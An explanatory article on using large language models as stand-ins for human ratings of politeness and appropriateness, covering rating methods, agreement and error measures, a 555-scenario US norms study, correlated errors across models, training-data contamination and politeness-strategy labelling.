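# Language models as stand-ins for human ratings of appropriateness and politeness

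## What a social rating is and how a language model supplies one

A social rating is a number or category that a person gives for how appropriate, polite or offensive a behaviour or text is. Suppose a company wants to know how politely its staff write to one another in 100,000 internal emails. It could pay people to rate them, or it could instruct a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, to rate the politeness of each email from 1 to 5. The model's numbers would be proxy ratings, meaning ratings used in place of ones from people.

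We can estimate the saving from Pei and Jurgens (2023), *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, which collected politeness ratings for 3,718 work emails. Each rater saw 50 emails, and each email received 6.7 ratings on average. At 6.7 ratings per email, the company needs 670,000 ratings from about 13,400 people. In a parallel task with Reddit comments, raters earned $12 an hour and took a median of 13 minutes to rate 50 items. If emails take the same time, the job requires about 2,900 hours and costs roughly $35,000 in wages.

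Automatic politeness scores are older than today's language models. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, had people rate about 11,000 online requests, trained a classifier on those ratings and used it to score about 400,000 requests. A language model often gets only an instruction, without rated examples, so its user starts out with no evidence of how well its scores match people's.

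### What human raters do

A rater gets an item, a question and a scale. For example, Pei and Jurgens asked raters to imagine that a colleague had sent them an email and to rate its politeness from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("very polite"). Specifying the sender matters because the same words might get a different rating if they came from a stranger or a manager.

Researchers then pool the ratings of each item into a consensus rating, which is the mean or, for categories, the majority choice. They do this because one person's rating is a noisy estimate of what people in general think. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), several people graded the same items from 0 to 4. Agreement between single graders was 0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The reliability of the panel's mean, by a related measure, was 0.80.

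The method of pooling also affects what the result means. Because people use a slider differently, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to that rater's own average and spread before averaging the five scores for each request. This removes differences in severity between raters, but it also removes the absolute level, so a score of 0 marks an average request, which need not be neutral.

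A consensus rating can be checked only against people's judgements. Two readers who disagree about whether an email is curt can't settle the question by rereading it, as they could if they disagreed about a date it mentioned. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes appropriateness as socially constructed, dependent on context and often arbitrary. A rating can therefore be accurate only relative to particular people, at a particular time and in a particular setting. Raters do make mistakes, such as misreading or clicking at random, and researchers try to filter these out. But as Pei and Jurgens point out, treating all disagreement as error assumes a single true answer, and for politeness there may not be one. Work of this kind is descriptive, a term that *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020)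 takes from ethics, because it predicts how a community judges without addressing whether the community judges well.

### The main collections of human ratings

Several datasets record how people judge particular behaviours in particular situations. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (1974), Price and Bouffard asked 52 undergraduates to judge 15 behaviours, including eating, arguing and belching, in each of 15 situations. Later studies copied this grid design. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova repeated the exercise with 37 behaviours in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023), which says the original behaviours came from diaries that students had kept for a day. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which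 collected ratings on a 6-point scale from 25,422 people in 90 societies, using a grid of 15 behaviours and 10 situations.

Others cover texts and stories:

- The Stanford Politeness Corpus is the set of requests that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues collected from Wikipedia and the question site Stack Exchange, with five US raters for each request.
- POPQUORN is Pei and Jurgens's dataset. It includes politeness ratings of emails and offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments, together with the age, gender, race and education of the raters.
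- Social Chemistry 101, by Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, holds 292,000 short rules of thumb about 104,000 situations, such as that running a blender at 5am is rude, with judgements of how good or bad the action is. For 400 of the rules, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) notes, there are labels from 50 people each.
- Scruples pairs 32,000 personal anecdotes from a Reddit forum with 625,000 votes by forum members on who was in the wrong.

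The text collections mostly reflect North American judgements. The Stanford raters lived in the United States, POPQUORN's sample matches the US population in sex, age and race, and Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America.

### Three questions to put to a model

A person who rates an email reports a reaction, and three people might rate the same email 3, 4 and 5. Someone who uses a language model to rate that email has to decide what to ask for, and that choice determines which reply would be correct.

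If the user asks how polite the email is without specifying whose judgement the model should match, the model returns a number that isn't tied to any population. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) call this kind of question an identity-free prompt in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*. Anyone who checks the number against a particular group's ratings has chosen that group afterwards.

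The user can instead ask what average a stated group would give, and then the right answer is 4. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did this for 555 everyday scenarios in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. Their prompt told the model to imagine that people from the United States had rated each scenario from 0 to 9, and to estimate the average to two decimals. The human participants, however, gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend comparing the two by arguing that a judgement of appropriateness mostly reports a shared norm, so every human rating is itself an estimate of the consensus. This argument is reasonable for a case like spitting in an elevator, but it fits less well where people know the norm and reject it. The comparison would be cleaner if people also had to guess the average, a test that Strimling and colleagues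 leave to future research.

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a person of a given age, gender, race or country. Sun and colleagues used a similar prompt, asking how offensive a White person would think a text is. For the example email, 3, 4 and 5 are each the right answer for somebody. A model that returned 4 for every persona would predict the group's average perfectly but show none of the disagreement within it. Success at predicting an average is not evidence of success at representing the people in the group, or vice versa.

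### From probabilities to a rating

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When the reply has to be a digit from 1 to 5, only the probabilities of those five digits matter. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which raises the constant *e* to the power of the model's raw score for each digit, then divides each result by the sum of all five so that the probabilities add up to 1.

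The simplest output is one number, either the most likely digit or a digit drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Random draws vary between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models scored the quality of each written response ten times. The scores changed with the random seed and clustered near the top of the scale, which left many ties. Averaging repeated draws reduces the variation, and Strimling and colleagues averaged five replies per scenario. If the probabilities are available, the user can compute the mean rating directly as 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 5 × P(5). The average of many random draws approaches the same value if the sampling settings don't change the probabilities.

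The mean keeps information that the most likely digit loses. Suppose a model gives one email probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the ratings 3, 4 and 5, and gives another 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the means are 3.7 and 4.3. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss as a main source of inconsistent scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two methods and found the mean consistently better, though the gap closed when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because the probabilities then concentrated on one digit. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scoring from the whole distribution usually works better than taking a single digit. These experiments tested models as graders of texts, so the mean is probably better for ratings of manners too, but that needs to be tested separately.

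Lourie and colleagues explain that if a model gives the rating 4 a probability of 0.5, this could mean a 50% chance that everyone would choose 4, or certainty that half of people would. The figure combines the model's uncertainty with the public's disagreement. Some methods, such as the one in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), train a model to bring its probabilities closer to the shares of raters who chose each point. Without such training, or at least a comparison with real ratings, the probabilities describe only the model, not how many people would choose each rating.

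### Measuring the match

The table shows an invented case: five emails, three raters and a model, all using the scale from 1 to 5.

| Email | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Consensus | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "This is useless. Redo it." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. "Need this by noon." | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. "Please send the figures." | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. "Thanks in advance for the figures." | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
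| 5. "Sorry to trouble you, but could you send the figures?" | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Correlation, usually Pearson's *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. For each email, we subtract the average consensus rating (2.6) from the consensus rating and the model's average rating (3.8) from the model's rating, then multiply the two differences. These products add up to 5.6. The squared differences add up to 5.2 for the consensus and 6.8 for the model, so the correlation is 5.6 / √(5.2 × 6.8), or 0.94. The maximum is 1, so the model looks excellent by this measure.

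Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and consensus in scale points. The model misses by 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.2 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart. The three raters are between 0.4 and 0.6 points from the consensus, which includes their own ratings. The model's ratings are all too high, and averaging repeated samples would not remove this systematic error. Subtracting 1.2 from each of them would cut the mean absolute error to 0.32 but leave the correlation at 0.94, because a constant shift does not affect correlation. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns that two raters can correlate perfectly even when one rates consistently higher than the other. Among the four models that Strimling and colleagues tested, the one with the highest correlation did not have the lowest error.

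An agreement coefficient measures how far raters agree beyond chance. The most common in this literature is Krippendorff's alpha. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, the disagreement between two ratings is the square of their difference. In the table, the average disagreement is 1.6 between two human ratings of the same email and 3.37 between any two of the 15 human ratings, regardless of email. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.6/3.37, or 0.53.

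One way to judge a model, used in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), is to add it to the pool of raters and recompute alpha. Here alpha falls from 0.53 to 0.50. The model rates more than a point too high, but alpha barely changes because the raters differ so much among themselves. This is one reason why formal tests of whether a model can replace a rater need more than this comparison.

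Low values of alpha need careful reading, because raters who often disagree can still produce a usable consensus when their ratings are averaged. In POPQUORN, alpha was 0.43 for politeness and 0.29 for offensiveness, but the averaged offensiveness ratings still correlated at 0.67 with scores that an earlier project had collected for the same comments. Alpha also drops when one category is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists four studies in which it fell below 0.45 even though raters gave the same label more than 85% of the time. For numerical ratings, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reporting both a measure of agreement and the mean absolute error.

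### What the rating is for

How much the model's error matters depends on what the company does with the ratings. If it wants a finding about people, such as the share of emails that colleagues would find polite, the ratings must be at the right level. If "polite" means a rating of 4 or more, the share is one email in five by the consensus ratings and three in five by the model's. Rating all 100,000 emails would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. A comparison between two departments can still be right if the model's ratings are all off by the same amount, because the error cancels out, but not if the model overrates one department's style more than the other's.

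The company may instead use the ratings as labels to train a downstream classifier, a separate and cheaper program that learns to sort new emails into polite and impolite. Each rating then only needs to put its email in the correct category, but the model puts emails 3 and 4 in the wrong one. If such mistakes were random, the classifier could partly average them out over many examples. Since they all go in the same direction, it will learn to repeat them.

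The ratings can also serve as a feature, one of several inputs a classifier uses to predict something else, such as whether an email will get a reply within a day. The shift of 1.2 points is harmless here, because the classifier learns how much weight to give a 4 or a 5. The rating only has to carry information about the outcome and keep the same meaning over time. If the provider replaces a model that rates 1.2 points too high with a version that rates 0.5 points too low, the learned weights no longer fit.

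## Predicting the average appropriateness rating in one country

A model's prediction of a group's average rating can be checked, because anyone with a survey can compute the right answer. Strimling and colleagues tested four models this way on everyday behaviour in the United States. Each model came closer to the average than at least 96% of the people who supplied the ratings. For simple statistical reasons, this is a fairly low standard, although it sounds very high.

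### The 555 scenarios

The 555 scenarios pair each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations. Examples are crying on a bus, flirting at a job interview and doing a jigsaw puzzle in church. In January 2023, 555 people rated scenarios through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The survey's organisers aimed for a balance of gender, age, political ideology and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario, although 555 people rating 50 scenarios each would give 50. The median standard error of the consensus ratings was 0.32, so a scenario's average is typically about a third of a point from the average a very large survey would give.

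Strimling and colleagues asked the models to estimate the average US rating and explained in the prompt how to read the short phrases. For example, "writing on a bus" means writing during the ride. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and the other three models that August. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Model | R² | Mean absolute error | People with a larger error | Error after rounding | People with a larger error, after rounding |
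|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% |

R² is the square of the correlation. A value of 0.89 means that a straight line through GPT-4.5's estimates accounts for 89% of the variation in the consensus ratings. The table includes rounded columns because people could give only whole numbers, while the models could give answers such as 6.35. The study's abstract lists GPT-4.5's unrounded 100% next to the rounded percentages for the other three models, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look larger than it is. Different people rated different scenarios, so some may have had harder ones. Strimling and colleagues therefore also compared each person with the models on only the scenarios that person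 had rated, and the results barely changed.

Other experiments have also found high correlations with average human judgements. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes another experiment on moral judgement, in which the correlation was almost perfect even though the model's ratings differed from the human means on most scenarios. The 555-scenario study is more informative because it also reports the size of the errors.

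With an error of 0.68 points, GPT-4.5 can separate clearly acceptable scenarios from clearly unacceptable ones, but it can't reliably rank close cases. If its errors follow a bell curve and are independent across scenarios, it would put two scenarios in the wrong order nearly one time in five when their true averages are one point apart, and less than one time in twenty when they are two points apart.

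### Why it is easy to beat one person

Strimling and colleagues don't report how far a single person's rating usually lies from the average, but we can estimate it from the standard error, which equals the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. With 40 ratings and a standard error of 0.32, the standard deviation is 0.32 × √40, or about 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 points. So a typical person's error is more than twice as large as GPT-4.5's.

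Most of that distance comes from disagreement between raters. Someone who rates kissing at the movies 8 is more than three points from the consensus of 4.57, even if 8 accurately reflects their own view. A predictor that estimates the middle of the ratings avoids this penalty.

Averaging several people's ratings also removes most of a single rater's error, because it divides the typical error by the square root of the number of people. One person's error is about 1.6, so the average of six people would have an error of about 1.6/√6, or 0.66. The consensus is an average of only about 40 ratings, which adds a little to every predictor's measured error. After allowing for this, GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as the average of six or seven people, and the other three models matched the average of about four or five.

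These figures are rough. They are based on the median scenario, as if it were typical of all 555, and don't account for ratings piling up at the ends of the scale when nearly everyone agrees. They also depend on the panel being a random draw from the same population. If each scenario had 50 ratings instead of 40, GPT-4.5 would match a panel of about eight people.

The calculation also explains why the percentages in the table are all so close to 100. A panel of four average Americans would have a measured error of about 0.85 and would therefore beat about 98% of individuals, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with an error of 0.87. A predictor can thus beat nearly everyone without an exceptional grasp of manners. Once it is as good as a small panel, the share of people it beats is a poor measure of how much it could still improve, and the error is more useful. A perfect predictor of the population's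 averages would still have an error of about 0.26 because of the noise in the consensus. GPT-4.5's error was well above that, so it had plenty of room to improve.

Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, argues that the test is "rigged in favor of humans" because human ratings define the right answers. This is true of people as a group, but the advantage is very small for an individual, who supplies about one fortieth of each average.

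Replacing a panel of six or seven raters is still useful to someone deciding whether to pay for ratings. Pei and Jurgens, for example, collected 6.7 ratings per email. But the equivalence to such a panel holds only on average across the 555 scenarios, and only for Americans' judgements of appropriateness. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports that, in a later survey of 90 societies, the share of people a model outperformed averaged between 46% and 82%, depending on the model.

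### When people also have to guess the average

The survey participants gave their own views, while the models predicted a mean. Strimling and colleagues defend this difference by treating each rating as a report of a shared norm. They cite research on pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately think, as evidence that people try to infer others' attitudes when making social judgements. But if people adjust their ratings to what they believe others think, and those beliefs are wrong, the consensus is an average of mistaken guesses as well as opinions. The argument is also not evidence of how well people would have predicted the mean.

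The same research group later ran that comparison in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026). They asked 320 people to estimate the population's average rating for each of the 555 scenarios, and compared these estimates with those of six models. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the difference in instructions doesn't explain all of the models' advantage, though beating the average person is a weaker result than beating 98% of people.

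The follow-up also offers a partial explanation. Even when asked to estimate an average, people often gave extreme answers, as if the behaviour had to be simply right or wrong. On a scale from 0 to 9, someone who correctly believes that most people disapprove of a behaviour, but answers 0 when the average is 3, is off by three points. Part of the human disadvantage may therefore come from difficulty turning a sound sense of the norm into a number. People might do much better after practising with a few known averages.

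Both experiments measure only knowledge of what people find appropriate. Haggstrom points out that a system can have this knowledge without tending to act on it.

### Errors that the models share

The average error is below one point, but some individual errors are very large. The table lists six of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5's rating was furthest from the consensus. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did, and the last column gives the error after averaging the four models' ratings.

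| Scenario | Consensus | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 | −0.69 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 | −1.92 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 | −3.35 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 | +2.41 |
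| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 | +2.38 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 | −2.63 |

Three of the four models rated reading in church as less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while these models treated reading as a private activity that interrupts the service. This doesn't explain the error by GPT-5, which rated it too high. All four models rated mumbling at the movies far too low. Strimling and colleagues propose that mumbling is usually viewed negatively, but is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four also overrated kissing at the movies, and the researchers suggest that films and novels may show the romance more often than the annoyance of people nearby.

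Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are guesses. In many of the worst cases, though, the phrase is so short that it can describe quite different acts. Running at a football game could mean playing in it or charging through the stands. A model has to predict how people will read the phrase as well as how they will judge the act. Researchers could separate the two by spelling out the meaning, for instance "read along in a hymn book during a church service", and collecting new ratings from both people and models. If the errors disappeared, they would have come from misreading the phrase rather than misjudging the norm.

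The list contains GPT-4.5's largest errors, so it makes GPT-4.5 look unusually bad. It represents the other three models more fairly, because their errors weren't used to choose the scenarios. Those models made 30 errors across the ten scenarios, 24 of them in the same direction as GPT-4.5's.

The pattern extends to the full set of 555 scenarios. Strimling and colleagues correlated the errors of each pair of models, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. The average correlation across the six pairs was 0.49, ranging from 0.29 between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.60 between GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A little of this comes from the survey. If the 40 or so people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually tolerant, every model will seem to have underrated it. By a rough estimate, removing that effect would lower the average correlation to about 0.43, so most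 of the similarity comes from the models.

### Why another person helps more than another model

Averaging several estimates works well if their errors are unrelated, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel. In the table above, three models offset much of GPT-4.5's error on waving to a friend, but the models' errors on mumbling at the movies didn't offset each other, so the average is as wrong as a single model's estimate.

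The general rule follows from the variance of a mean. Suppose that *m* models all have the same error variance, σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their summed error contains *m* terms of σ², one for each model, and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. To get the variance of the average, we divide by *m*²:

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*]

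Adding models shrinks the part that contains *m* but doesn't change ρ. With four models and a correlation of 0.49, the bracket equals 0.62. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls to √0.62, or 79%, of a single model's error. The four models had an average error of 0.78 points, which would drop to about 0.61. It would drop to 0.39 if the four models' errors were unrelated, but only to 0.55 with unlimited models at a correlation of 0.49. Averaging also wouldn't remove any tendency of all the models to rate too high or too low.

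Adding three models to GPT-4.5 lowers the error only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.61. This raises the accuracy from that of a panel of six or seven people to that of a panel of eight or nine.

If people are drawn at random from the right population and give their own ratings, their average has no shared error, because the population's average is what we want to predict. The average of ten such people has an error of about 0.51 points, which keeps falling towards zero as more people are added. Because this error is unrelated to the model's, a model as accurate as a panel of 6.5 people can be combined with a panel of 10 to match a panel of 16.5, with an error of about 0.40 points.

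Combining GPT-4.5's estimate with human ratings requires sensible weights. After removing the noise in the consensus, GPT-4.5's error alone is about 0.63. Averaging its estimate equally with one person's rating raises the error to about 0.87, because a single rating is so noisy. Giving that rating only 13% of the weight lowers the error to 0.59. For the panel of ten, the best weight for the model is about 40%.

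The results of Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues agree with this reasoning. Different models, and different runs of the same model, made similar errors, so averaging models brought little improvement. People's individual estimates were much worse, but their errors varied from person to person, so averaging improved them dramatically. Combinations of people and models were substantially more accurate than either group. However, people in that experiment guessed the average instead of giving their own views, and people can share a misconception about the average. If everyone thinks Americans are stricter about swearing than they are, averaging a thousand guesses won't remove the error, which honest ratings from a representative sample would avoid. For most purposes it is safer to ask people for their own views.

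*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different task, in which people and models judged whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping one demographic group for another. The study measured the similarity of errors with the Q-statistic, which is 0 if two judges' mistakes are unrelated and approaches 1 if they fail on the same items. It averaged 0.39 among people and 0.86 among models. Majority voting helped people more, raising their accuracy from 55% to 61.1%, but it also raised the models' accuracy from 61% to 65.2%.

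In that experiment, only a minority of the models showed a significant gender bias individually, but their average did. Averaging removes the random part of each model's error, which makes the shared part easier to see. Mixed groups of people and models did best, provided that the models were good. When Abels and Lenaerts picked the models at random and gave every member an equal vote, mixed groups generally performed between all-human and all-model groups, though larger mixed groups eventually outperformed both. Weights that varied with the topic of the headline and favoured members who had done well on similar headlines gave consistently better results than equal votes.

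In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) distinguishes estimates that differ from errors that are weakly correlated. Two models can give different numbers for every scenario and still be wrong in the same direction. Douven asked 15 models for the probability of events on a prediction market. A simple logistic regression, trained on past questions to weight the models, was more accurate than any single model and than ordinary averages of their estimates. Learning such weights requires questions with known answers, so for social norms, somebody has to collect human ratings for at least some of the scenarios.

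### Whether the models had seen the answers

The ratings in the 555-scenario study apparently come from the survey that Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova published in 2023, and Price and Bouffard's original results have been public since 1974. Models released in 2025 could have learned from either source. If they did, their accuracy on these scenarios would overstate how well they predict unpublished ratings.

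This problem is called contamination. A model trained on the survey's table of averages may only be able to repeat it, whereas a model that learned about manners from thousands of complaints about people who talk in cinemas can apply what it learned to a new case.

The models can't have just reproduced the published averages from memory. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while the published average was 7.72, and its errors averaged 0.68 points across the whole set. Partial recall is harder to rule out, because a model might have learned a few of the averages, or something from a discussion of the results, and predicted those scenarios more accurately because of it.

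Forecasting research shows how large the effect of contamination can be. Douven compared models on questions whose answers might have been in their training data, and again on questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended. The apparent advantage of large commercial models over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. Contamination probably matters less for norms, because a norm is reflected in many kinds of text, while the outcome of an event is a single fact that is either in the training data or not. The same kind of test is still needed to check this.

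The 90-society survey comes close to testing the models on ratings published after their training data ends. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) announced the survey's results in October 2025. Douven puts the end of training data at about September 2024 for GPT-5.4 and August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, both models' estimates correlated at 0.86, on average, with the ratings from Western societies, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 in the US study. The models therefore seem to keep most of their accuracy on newer data. The evidence is imperfect, however, because the results may have been online before the announcement, and 120 of the 150 scenarios had already appeared in an international survey published in 2011.

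Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies by altering a word or two in each. In one scenario, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. When they replaced an elderly neighbour who just misses an elevator with an elderly mosquito, people's average rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22 and the model's from −3.47 to −3.28.

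The model seems to respond to familiar text rather than to what the sentence means. But a model may also treat an odd phrase as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and it did react to some changes. When breaking a wounded fighter's hand became taking it, the model's rating rose from −3.94 to −2.59, slightly more than people's did. The experiment shows that a model can correlate highly with people on published items and still make gross errors on similar new ones, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current models.

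A better test for everyday norms would combine familiar behaviours and places in new ways, such as whistling in a pharmacy or playing cards in a waiting room. Researchers would collect human ratings of these scenarios after the models' training had ended, then compare the models' errors on them with their errors on the published scenarios. Entirely new behaviours would be less suitable, because a model might do badly on them simply because its training data contained no relevant text. The old and new scenarios would also need similar numbers of raters and levels of disagreement, since both affect the measured error.

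## Rating the politeness of wording

Most people can judge an act such as "read in church" without knowing who is reading. Politeness is harder to rate because it depends on how somebody says something. "Send me the figures" and "Could you possibly send me the figures?" make the same request in different ways. The relation between speaker and hearer matters too, since a stranger may find the first version rude while a close colleague may find the second oddly stiff. Sometimes the speaker's private opinion also matters. Calling a friend's recital "interesting" is praise if the speaker enjoyed it and a tactful evasion if not, but a language model rating the remark is usually given only the words.

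### Four ways to make a request

Much research on politeness uses a theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in a 1987 book, *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*. Its central idea is face, a person's public self-image. Requests, criticism and disagreement can threaten the listener's face, and speakers choose their wording to manage that threat. The theory distinguishes four strategies, shown here with an invented request.

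| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("bald on-record") | Makes the request without softening it | "Send me the sales figures by noon." |
| Positive politeness | Shows approval or common ground | "You're great at this, Sam. Let's get those sales figures out by noon." |
| Negative politeness | Makes the imposition seem smaller | "Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly send me the sales figures by noon?" |
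| Off-record | Hints, and leaves the listener to infer the request | "I can't start my report until I've seen the sales figures." |

"Negative" politeness refers to respecting the listener's wish to be left alone, for example by apologising or hedging, and doesn't imply rudeness. The best strategy depends on the speaker and listener's relative power, their social distance and the size of the request, so direct wording can be polite between friends. The strategies therefore describe kinds of wording rather than degrees of politeness. A model could identify every strategy correctly and still misjudge how polite people will find a message.

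Off-record wording depends most on information outside the text. Sam may hear the last example as a request or as a complaint about a busy day, and the speaker can later deny having asked for anything.

### The Stanford Politeness Corpus

People often disagree about politeness, even in the clearer cases. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of how errors in model labels affect research findings, used the Stanford Politeness Corpus for two of its 37 labelling tasks. It left out the neutral requests and kept only the polite and impolite ones. Krippendorff's alpha among the five raters was 0.38 for requests from Wikipedia and 0.26 for those from Stack Exchange. These were the lowest values of any task with a reported alpha, and the average was 0.91. The study treats the human labels as free of error in every task, which is hard to justify for politeness.

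This disagreement limits how well any model can appear to do. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one person's rating, *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is:

reliability of the average = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With five raters, this gives about 0.75 for Wikipedia and 0.64 for Stack Exchange. Even a model that exactly predicted the population's average rating for every request would be expected to correlate with the five-person consensus at only 0.87 and 0.80, the square roots of these figures. So a correlation of 0.80 would be excellent for the Stack Exchange requests but poor for the 555 everyday scenarios, where all four models exceeded 0.90.

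Early language models were well below this kind of limit. In a 2023 benchmark of social-science labelling tasks, models sorted 498 requests from the corpus into polite, neutral and impolite. The benchmark used the F1 measure, which combines the share of a category's items that a model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right. On average across the three categories, random guessing scored 33 out of 100, the best model working from instructions alone scored about 60, and a smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 76.

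GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 76% of the neutral requests and 67% of the polite ones, but only 9% of the impolite ones. Three of the tested models all mislabelled the same 81 requests and gave the same wrong label for 54 of them, so a majority vote would not have corrected these errors.

Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current accuracy, but they do show why a single average is not enough. Errors of this kind also distort conclusions about the whole collection. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) included 5,480 requests from the same two websites in its tests. Estimates based only on model labels often had confidence intervals that missed the true value, a problem that a sample of human ratings can correct.

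### A judge that did well on easy examples

In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether wording affects how AI agents play Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. They used a language model, GPT Luna 5.6, to label the politeness strategy of each message, given the message, the speaker's identity and the phase of the game. The model labelled each message three times, and the researchers kept the majority label.

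To check the judge, the researchers took 13 messages from earlier games and had another model rewrite each one in all four strategies. Three of the direct rewrites failed an automatic check, so the original messages replaced them. Two of the researchers then labelled the 52 items without knowing the intended strategies. They agreed on 43 items, and the judge's label matched theirs on 91% of those.

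Li and colleagues also tested the judge on 135 pieces of feedback on someone's performance, such as a recital or a presentation, from Zhao and Hawkins (2025), *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. The judge labelled 70% of them correctly. The table shows the number correct for each kind of item.

| Strategy, according to the human labels | Werewolf rewrites | Feedback on performances |
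|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12 of 12 | 31 of 31 |
| Positive politeness | 11 of 12 | 32 of 45 |
| Negative politeness | 10 of 10 | 31 of 45 |
| Off-record | 6 of 9 | 1 of 14 |
| All | 39 of 43 | 95 of 135 |

Li and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient for two raters who sort items into categories. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by its largest possible value. For the feedback, the observed agreement was 0.704, and the agreement expected by chance was 0.273, given how often the judge and the human labellers used each category. Kappa was therefore (0.704 − 0.273) / (1 − 0.273), or 0.59. For the rewrites, it was 0.88.

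The 91% figure comes from an easy test. A model had written the rewrites to display a particular strategy, so the cues were probably stronger than in ordinary messages, and the figure leaves out the nine items on which the researchers disagreed, four of which involved off-record wording. On all 52 items, the judge matched one researcher 42 times and the other 43 times, which is still a good result because the researchers matched each other only 43 times.

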